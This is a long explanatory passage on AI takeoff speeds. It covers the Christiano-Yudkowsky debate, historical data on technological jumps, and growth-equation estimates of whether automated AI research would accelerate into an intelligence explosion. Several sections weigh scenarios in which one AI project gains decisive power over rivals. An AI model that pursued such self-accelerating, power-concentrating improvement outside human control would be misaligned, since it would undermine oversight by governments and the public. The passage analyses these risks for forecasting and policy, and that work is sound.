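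The astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression helps to create the people whom Bostrom fears. The effect is named after a scientist in a Liu Cixin novel who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarianism turns many such people against humanity, there are security reasons as well as liberal ones to oppose it.

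Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many willing people a future technology would require. Halving their number is a shift of about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, it would prevent disaster in only 5 to 10 percent of cases. By the same calculation, if surveillance doubled the number of such people, it would add only about as much to the risk, so Ćirković's effect is a weak argument against the Panopticon as well.

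Ćirković also proposed identifying "black ball" technologies before anyone invents them. Researchers would map how technologies depend on one another, like the technology tree in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research and leave everyone else alone. For a liberal, this is far more attractive than making everyone wear a camera. But it requires people to foresee inventions that have usually surprised them, and a good map of the dangers would also help anyone who wanted to cause harm.

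## Why many forecasters expected a gradual takeoff, 2018 to 2023

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the most influential case for a gradual takeoff in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", although he thought an intelligence explosion very likely. He disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly about the years just before superintelligence. They imagined one project suddenly pulling far ahead in a fairly normal world, while Christiano thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world by then.

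Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by length, but as the research group AI Impacts points out, it is usually unclear what would count as a takeoff having happened. Christiano proposed a test based on world output, under which a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. At the recent growth rate of about 3 percent a year, output doubles in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, so he was predicting at least four years of growth at about six times the recent rate before it rose to more than thirty times that rate.

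Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of a machine is easier to build, so it normally comes first. If it is almost as useful, people will already be using it when the better one arrives. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transforms the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a rival could have used a slightly weaker AI to gain military power sooner. He admitted that nuclear weapons were a big exception, but he had seen no equally strong argument that AI would be another.

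Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it. At some point AI might make the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Another doubling might take six months, and the next one three. The last doublings would be extremely quick, but people would have lived through the slower ones first. He thought people could skip the slower ones, making a hard takeoff very likely, if they refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

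### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay in a long online exchange that September. Yudkowsky accepted that something slightly worse always comes first, but denied that it must be nearly as useful or arrive years earlier. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor started up, the pile of uranium was almost a reactor but was useless as a source of power. If each fission sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

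Human researchers already improve AI every year, and any help from AI adds to what they do, so AI would not have to begin improving from a standstill. Christiano expected progress to speed up noticeably once AI contributed more than the humans did. He estimated that AI would then take about a year to become twice as useful, because he saw no reason why it would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds.

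Yudkowsky also thought that world output was the wrong thing to watch. He believed regulation held back most of the economy more than a shortage of cleverness did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but had to wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He expected output to grow by about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. Yudkowsky's view has fit events better so far. AI improved enormously after 2021, but through 2025 world output still grew by only about 3 percent a year. The test remains unresolved because neither doubling has happened.

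When Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) resumed their argument in November, they also disagreed about where AGI would come from. Christiano agreed that his view depended on AGI coming from a crowded, well-funded part of the industry, where competitors have already found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thought the decisive AI might be an odd prototype like the Wright brothers' plane, which was a tiny part of all the work on transport. Events since then have supported Christiano's view on this question. The most capable systems have come from large language models, the most heavily funded approach, and by 2026 a few companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

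### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to gradual takeoff was the human species. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the world.

Christiano answered this in the original essay. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and breeding, not for skill at science or engineering, and human technology was a side effect of changes selected for other reasons. A quantity that nobody is optimising can jump suddenly. AI companies, by contrast, want useful machines, so if a small change made an AI far more useful, they would look for it early and accept a clumsy version of it.

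Yudkowsky thought this answer left out the most important fact. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet it turned an ancestral ape into a creature that builds reactors. He concluded that some small changes in the design of a mind must produce very large changes in what it can do, regardless of what evolution selected for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reply to Christiano, argues that what chimpanzees lack is culture. They have good memories and social skills, but no nonhuman animal has even a simple version of language. It is still unclear whether AI developers will try every simple change that might have a large effect. They have a motive to do so, which evolution did not, but that doesn't mean they will know which changes to try.

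In November Yudkowsky restated the argument with an analogy. For most of human history, people were slower than cheetahs. An investor who wanted fast animals would have kept breeding better cheetahs and ignored humans until they were about to invent the car. Investors might likewise fund profitable robots and overlook the research that leads to AGI until it was nearly finished. Christiano replied that he cared less about when AGI would make a better robot than about when it could replace the engineers who design robots. He saw no parallel to this in evolution, because early humans did not help natural selection produce better humans. Even an AI that was only fairly good at research would be extremely valuable to the companies developing it, and he expected this to begin years before AGI.

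### Two forecasters try to bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano both wanted to settle their disagreement with predictions, but they struggled to find near-term events on which their predictions differed. Both expected the world to look normal at first. Yudkowsky thought it would then end suddenly, while Christiano thought steady growth would eventually become overwhelming.

A program called EfficientZero briefly seemed to be evidence against Christiano's view. It learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million, and Yudkowsky suggested that a leap like this would falsify Christiano's view. The 2,000-fold difference was misleading because MuZero had also learned to play better. An outside estimate put the real gain in efficiency at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous advances had been fourfold and twofold, so the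 new one was more or less on trend, and DeepMind soon published a similar result. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the episode counted in Christiano's favor. Yudkowsky added, reasonably, that a world with occasional jumps also looks smooth in most weeks, so a fair test of their views would have to cover years.

Yudkowsky made a better forecast than Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2022, Christiano gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, because he had thought this result twice as likely. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could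 already solve. If so, AI had improved at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but the medal was not evidence of a sudden jump.

Christiano also misjudged how long a technological lead can last. He predicted in 2021 that rivals would erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips, but by 2025 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. This is a problem for a view that relies on competition to keep any company from getting far ahead.

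### How often technology jumps

Christiano said that his argument had a good historical record, and Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had assumed smooth progress was normal. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts had been trying to find out whether it was. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

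They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800 with a new machine. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counted as large, and also as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point did not belong to it.

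Ten events passed both tests. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships |
| Two transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of man-made objects |
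| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

The largest recent one was the atomic bomb. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, and then a single invention made them more than 2,000 times as powerful again, which amounts to roughly 7,000 years of progress. (It was not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up.)

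Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) contained a large, robust jump. That rate is far too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing cases and looked for inventions that people thought were abrupt. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and includes a guess that about 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. The 32 percent also counts a jump at any point in the period that AI Impacts examined, which for some trends was centuries. In any given year, the average chance of a large, robust jump in one of AI Impacts' trends was about one in a thousand.

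These numbers and the study's two AI trends support Christiano's starting point. Chess programs improved so evenly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend in recognising images.

The base rate of sudden jumps in technology is weaker evidence against a hard takeoff than it seems, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. If AI's ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold gain overnight, and a hundred-year jump is larger than even Yudkowsky's argument requires. A project that made two years of progress in a week might leave its rivals helpless, but AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump.

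Two of Grace's other findings give Yudkowsky some support. First, aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years before 1919, but they did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough. The record then rose about fourfold at once. An AI might likewise improve steadily at many skills but make little difference until it could do a whole job without help. Second, trends that jumped often then grew at a new rate. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

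A commenter on the November exchange pointed out that, in one set of estimates of world output, growth had twice accelerated faster than Christiano's test allows, around the time people took up farming. Christiano had believed there was no such precedent and conceded the mistake, though he suspected that better data would show a more gradual change.

### Automating one task at a time

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, focused more on the wording of the classic argument than on past technologies. In a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mostly pictured a "brain in a box", a single, very capable machine that appears in a world where AI had done little. He thought it more plausible that many systems would gradually take over more tasks.

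AI research consists of many different jobs, such as writing code, choosing experiments and designing chips. If machines take them over one by one, the feedback loop speeds up research gradually, and self-improvement has no obvious starting date. Garfinkel also argued that developers would meet smaller failures first and have a strong incentive to fix them, because customers don't want machines that do the wrong thing. He was surprised that so few people had closely examined the influential arguments he was criticizing.

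The first half of this claim has held up well. AI reached the public as a series of chatbots and coding tools from several companies, each somewhat better than the last. His point about failures is harder to judge. Developers have seen and fixed many of them, but a company may fix only the failures it notices, and may release a system anyway because of competition.

Tom Davidson turned this gradual automation into a model in 2023, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy called *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. The model has three main inputs:

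1. The compute needed to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess was $10^{36}$ operations, vastly more than anyone had used, and he considered it highly uncertain.
2. The gap between that figure and the compute needed for AI that can do only 20 percent of the tasks. His best guess was a factor of 10,000.
3. The growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. It grows as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and software improves. As AI takes over tasks in research, it speeds up the work on both chips and software.

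Davidson's median estimate for the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100 percent was about three years. For effective compute to grow 10,000-fold in that time, it has to grow about 22-fold a year on average. Part of this growth comes from higher spending on training, and automated research contributes more towards the end.

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap. At the same average pace, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half to cross, and a 100-million-fold gap would take six years. Nobody knew how to measure the gap. The argument about chimpanzees is largely about its size, because a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and anyone who takes that ratio as a guide will expect a small gap and a fast takeoff.

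It is too early to say whether Davidson was right. Economists do not measure what share of 2020's tasks AI could readily do, so people can disagree about whether his three years have begun. The general picture in Davidson's model, that AI speeds up research before it can do all of that work, fits the acceleration that outside evaluators measured at Anthropic in 2026.

### What a few years would leave for politics

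A "gradual" takeoff had come to mean a much shorter one than before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes the gradual view Hanson defended in 2008, in which inventions accumulate over decades or centuries. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff could count as gradual if four years of rapid growth were followed by one of extreme growth. These forecasters expected a short takeoff because they had accepted most of Good's argument. They believed in the feedback loop but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much of it people would see.

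Davidson's three-year estimate also covers the period before AGI, and a hard takeoff starts once AGI is reached. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year. Someone could therefore accept his whole model and still expect a hard takeoff after about three years of warning.

A four-year doubling would give useful warning, because most democracies would hold at least one national election during it and nobody could overlook an economy growing by 19 percent a year. Christiano expected that people would already be alarmed by then. In the September exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much the warning would help. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when everyone could see the danger and regulators still kept to their usual pace. But governments also closed borders within weeks and committed trillions of dollars. They used existing measures quickly but changed their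 own procedures more slowly, which suggests that courts and legislatures would need emergency plans for AI before the growth began.

A gradual takeoff also makes it harder for one project to overpower everyone else. If effective compute grows 22-fold a year, a rival six months behind has about a fifth of the leader's. The rival would be at a serious disadvantage, but it might still be able to defend itself or join with others against the leader. However, Christiano expected large coalitions with a lot of money and hardware to beat small ones. In his scenario, Google and similar companies grow from about 1 percent of the American economy each to a combined 10 to 20 percent. Democracies have taxes and competition law to deal with companies that become too powerful, but none has had to use them on firms that grew so fast and needed so few workers.

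Christiano did not think governments could safely ignore a faster takeoff. In the comments on the November exchange, he gave about a 30 percent chance that output would double in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to something like Yudkowsky's much more abrupt scenario.

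## The growth model behind a software intelligence explosion

Davidson's three years end when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Bostrom called the second effect recalcitrance and had no number for it. Economists and forecasters have since tried to estimate it with an equation that Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain economic growth.

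### The research equation

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, in terms of efficiency. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. It is easier to work with the pace of progress in percentage terms, which comes from dividing both sides by $A$:

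$$g = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda = 0.6$, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or get in one another's way.

The exponent $\beta$ (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta = 0.5$, once software has doubled, the same researchers make progress at 71 percent of their earlier pace. In 1996, Hanson told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky needed an argument that each doubling would take the same amount of work. With $\beta$ above zero, each doubling takes more work than the last.

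While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, the amount of labour is the compute available to run AI researchers, $C$, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it:

$$L = C A.$$

(Solomonoff's model had a similar feedback through cheaper chips, but no $\beta$.) In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so $C$ is a constant. Putting $CA$ in place of $L$ gives

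$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad g = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the pace rises as software improves. If they are equal, software keeps growing exponentially at the same rate, and if $\lambda$ is smaller, progress gradually slows. Most writers express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

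The growth model depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling, so progress accelerates.

Here $r$ always means $\lambda/\beta$, but Ord uses $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. Both equal 1 when $\lambda = \beta$, so the threshold is the same, but away from it the two values usually differ.

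### Worked cases

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the first doubling after full automation takes three months. That doubling gives the company twice as many AI researchers. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the extra researchers multiply the pace by 1.52, but new ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so the second doubling takes 7 percent less time than the first. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the extra researchers multiply the pace by 1.93, the product is 1.37, and the second doubling takes 27 percent less time. Each later doubling is shorter than the one before it by the same percentage.

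| $\lambda$ | $r$ | Ord's exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 42 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same | 30 months | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 22 months | 40 months |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 27% shorter | 11 months | 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even with $r$ at 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, that takes only three and a half years. So an $r$ below 1 means that progress is slowing down, though it may have started out very fast.

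The case with $r = 1.2$ is less explosive than it looks. Software must become ten billion times as efficient before progress is ten times faster, and efficiency may well hit some limit before then. With $r = 1.9$, a 170-fold improvement in efficiency is enough.

These cases also differ in how much warning they give. In the equation, the pace doubles halfway to the date at which software would become infinitely good, though Ord, like Solomonoff, does not take the infinity literally. A legislature that waited for proof of this doubling would have about 18 months before the pace reached ten times its starting level if $r$ were 1.2, but only four and a half months if $r$ were 1.9.

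### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has seen fully automated AI research yet, so the estimates of $r$ come from research by people. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while the research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. That means $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software, and so

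$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed full automation and asked whether progress would then accelerate. They divided the rate of efficiency gains in several areas of software by the growth of research inputs, and got values of $r$ from 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

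Later that year, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They used the number of papers published in each field, taken from the OpenAlex catalogue, as a proxy for research effort. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement for each field, without yearly figures, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

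One average is not enough to determine both $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Ho and Whitfill therefore used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. They followed a procedure from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). To avoid assuming an explosion in advance, they chose starting assumptions under which plain exponential growth was the typical outcome.

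The central estimates of $r$ run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between 1.07 and 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, is so wide that it is barely informative. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. All of these ranges assume that the data and the equation are correct.

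Counting papers about language models misses much of the work inside companies. It also misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight in research effort because it took about that share of the research budget. On those figures, effort doubled 1.66 times a year and software efficiency 1.59 times, which makes $r$ about 0.96.

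This second estimate could be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of $r$.

The answer also depends heavily on the rate of software progress, and published estimates disagree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all stages together. In the OpenAI calculation, these rates give an $r$ of 0.8 and 2.0, respectively. The same data on staff and spending can therefore support a fizzle or an explosion, depending on which measure of software progress is used.

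These measures also don't match the equation. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses while working, but most estimates of $r$ use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to build a model of a given ability. Tadepalli focused most on running efficiency, which he inferred from the prices of models that anyone can download, but he had only a few models over a short period and combined the result with three estimates based on training. He estimated $r$ at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.83 for computer chess, where the record of progress is much better.

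Nearly all of these estimates have two other problems. Compute grew very quickly over the same years, and some software improvements only work well at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much bigger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore have come from more chips, in which case $r$ would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and counting those would raise $r$.

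The evidence makes it quite plausible that $r$ is above 1, but not likely enough to rely on. The highest central estimate, which is for language models, uses the weakest measure of effort, and the two estimates closest to what AI companies do are both very near 1.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation if $r$ stayed at the estimated level and nothing else slowed progress. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

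The calculation is short:

1. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the pace by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone now doubles training efficiency.
4. The pace passes ten times its starting level by the ninth doubling, and nine doublings take

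$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

The weak point is the first step. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If researchers duplicated each other's work, doubling their number would less than double the rate of progress, and the standard version of the model does not allow $\lambda$ above 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say that the data cannot determine $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, but hope that the ratio between them is still about right.

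If only the ratio $r$ is reliable, it can show whether progress would accelerate but not how soon, because the timetable depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If $r$ stays the same and $\lambda$ drops to 1, the highest value the standard model permits, $\beta$ falls to 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, which fits the older studies better, it takes 32 months.

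The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Software that triples in efficiency each year, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, takes seven and a half months to double. Using that doubling time lengthens the 17 months to 29, or to more than three years if $\lambda$ is also 1. If $r$ is below 1, which two of the three ranges allow, progress never becomes ten times faster.

The calculation may also be too cautious, because it starts from today's pace, as if full automation brought no immediate gain. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the article that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million given the uncertainty, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. To get the estimate, they divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips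 can generate in a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on research tasks lasting up to a working day.

If the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight, progress would immediately become 63 times faster under the equation with $\lambda = 0.6$, which few people would believe. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Much of the gain would also come before any such jump, as AI took over one task after another. Still, some jump in speed seems likely, and it would make the tenfold date earlier.

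The 1.5-year figure is a reasonable illustration of how fast the loop could run, but a poor forecast, because fairly small changes to the inputs move the date by a year or more in either direction.

### What the equation leaves out

The model describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, while Good's argument was about machines becoming more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. In the equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

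Ord concludes that the model is something of a lower bound, since an AI could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient. That is right if the equation describes efficiency correctly, but it does not settle the value of $r$. Ho and Whitfill note that a gain in intelligence might help research far more than extra copies would, which would raise $r$. Intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower $r$.

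This gap matters greatly for a hard takeoff, because nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency separate AGI from superintelligence. If there are only two, and the first lasts three months, the transition takes about six months even with $r$ at 0.8. If there are 20, the transition takes almost three years with $r$ at 1.2. An $r$ above 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard takeoff, although it makes one more likely.

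The equation also has no upper limit, so $r$ stays the same however good the software gets. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Economists have mostly tested the equation where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while an explosion would involve growth hundreds of times faster.

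The equation above also assumes that AI does all the research. To cover the period before full automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply $r$ by the percentage increase in research effort that comes from a 1 percent gain in software efficiency. That figure is 1 under full automation. It is lower while people still do much of the research, so $r$ has to be higher for progress to sustain its own acceleration. If a 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds only half a percent to research effort, $r$ has to be above 2.

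Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how close AI progress was in 2026 to sustaining its own acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and calculated that progress would cross that threshold if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, and the gain was growing. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

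Finally, the equation assumes that chips are used only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments, the tasks that may be hard to automate, and the time each round of improvement takes. Ho and Whitfill worked out a simple correction for the chips needed for experiments. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and its supply is fixed, every estimate of $r$ falls to a third of its value. The figure of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and none of their estimates remains above 1.

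## What could slow the feedback loop

The correction that lowers the language-model figure from 1.89 to 0.63 assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The correction is unnecessary if they can do so easily, and much too small if they can hardly do so at all.

### Chips for experiments

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A great deal depends on σ when AI researchers multiply but chips for experiments do not:

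| σ | What more AI researchers add | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Research effort keeps growing with their number | $r$ above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Effort grows, but only by labour's share | $r$ times labour's share above 1 |
| Below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The condition in the last row is hard to believe, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

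Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages and got two opposite answers.

Their raw-compute version assumes that research depends on the total amount of computation. It estimates σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers could easily replace chips. Their frontier-experiments version assumes that research depends on how many tests a company can run at the scale of its largest models, and it estimates σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

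The same records can support both answers. Suppose wages stay flat, the price of computation halves, and a company buys eight times as much computation per researcher. σ is then 3 if it is calculated from the amount of computation. But suppose the company's largest model has also grown eightfold, so a test at that scale now costs four times as much. If the company still runs as many of these tests per researcher as before, σ calculated from the number of tests is 0.

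Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. Taking the size of the largest models into account changed the estimate enormously, which counts against the raw-compute version, because it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure. But the frontier-experiments version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

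Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in this ratio would not distort the results if the ratio had stayed constant, but a gap this wide shows how little outsiders know about it. The data set has only 27 entries, each for one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89.

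The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which supports the optimists. But if tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, a company gets only a one-time gain. It can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power, but those tests must still grow as the largest models do. To avoid that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

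Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest how companies could settle the matter. The best way would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff achieved almost as much as doubling both, compute would be a weak constraint. If it achieved almost nothing, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would be very unlikely.

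Chips could also hold back software because some improvements, like the transformer, work best at large scale. Tadepalli reports work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If future ideas are similar, a company that stopped adding chips might soon find little left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that compute was growing fast throughout those years, so researchers had much more reason to look for ideas that work at large scale than for any others, and nobody has yet tried hard to improve AI on a fixed stock of chips.

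### Weak links

Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks that must come together in fixed proportions, and 100 people do them, ten to a task. AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them instantly and for free. All 100 people move to the tenth task and get through it ten times as fast, so research as a whole runs ten times as fast. Making the AI better at its nine tasks can't speed research up any further. Economists call the tenth task a weak link. If AI took over 99 percent of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold speedup.

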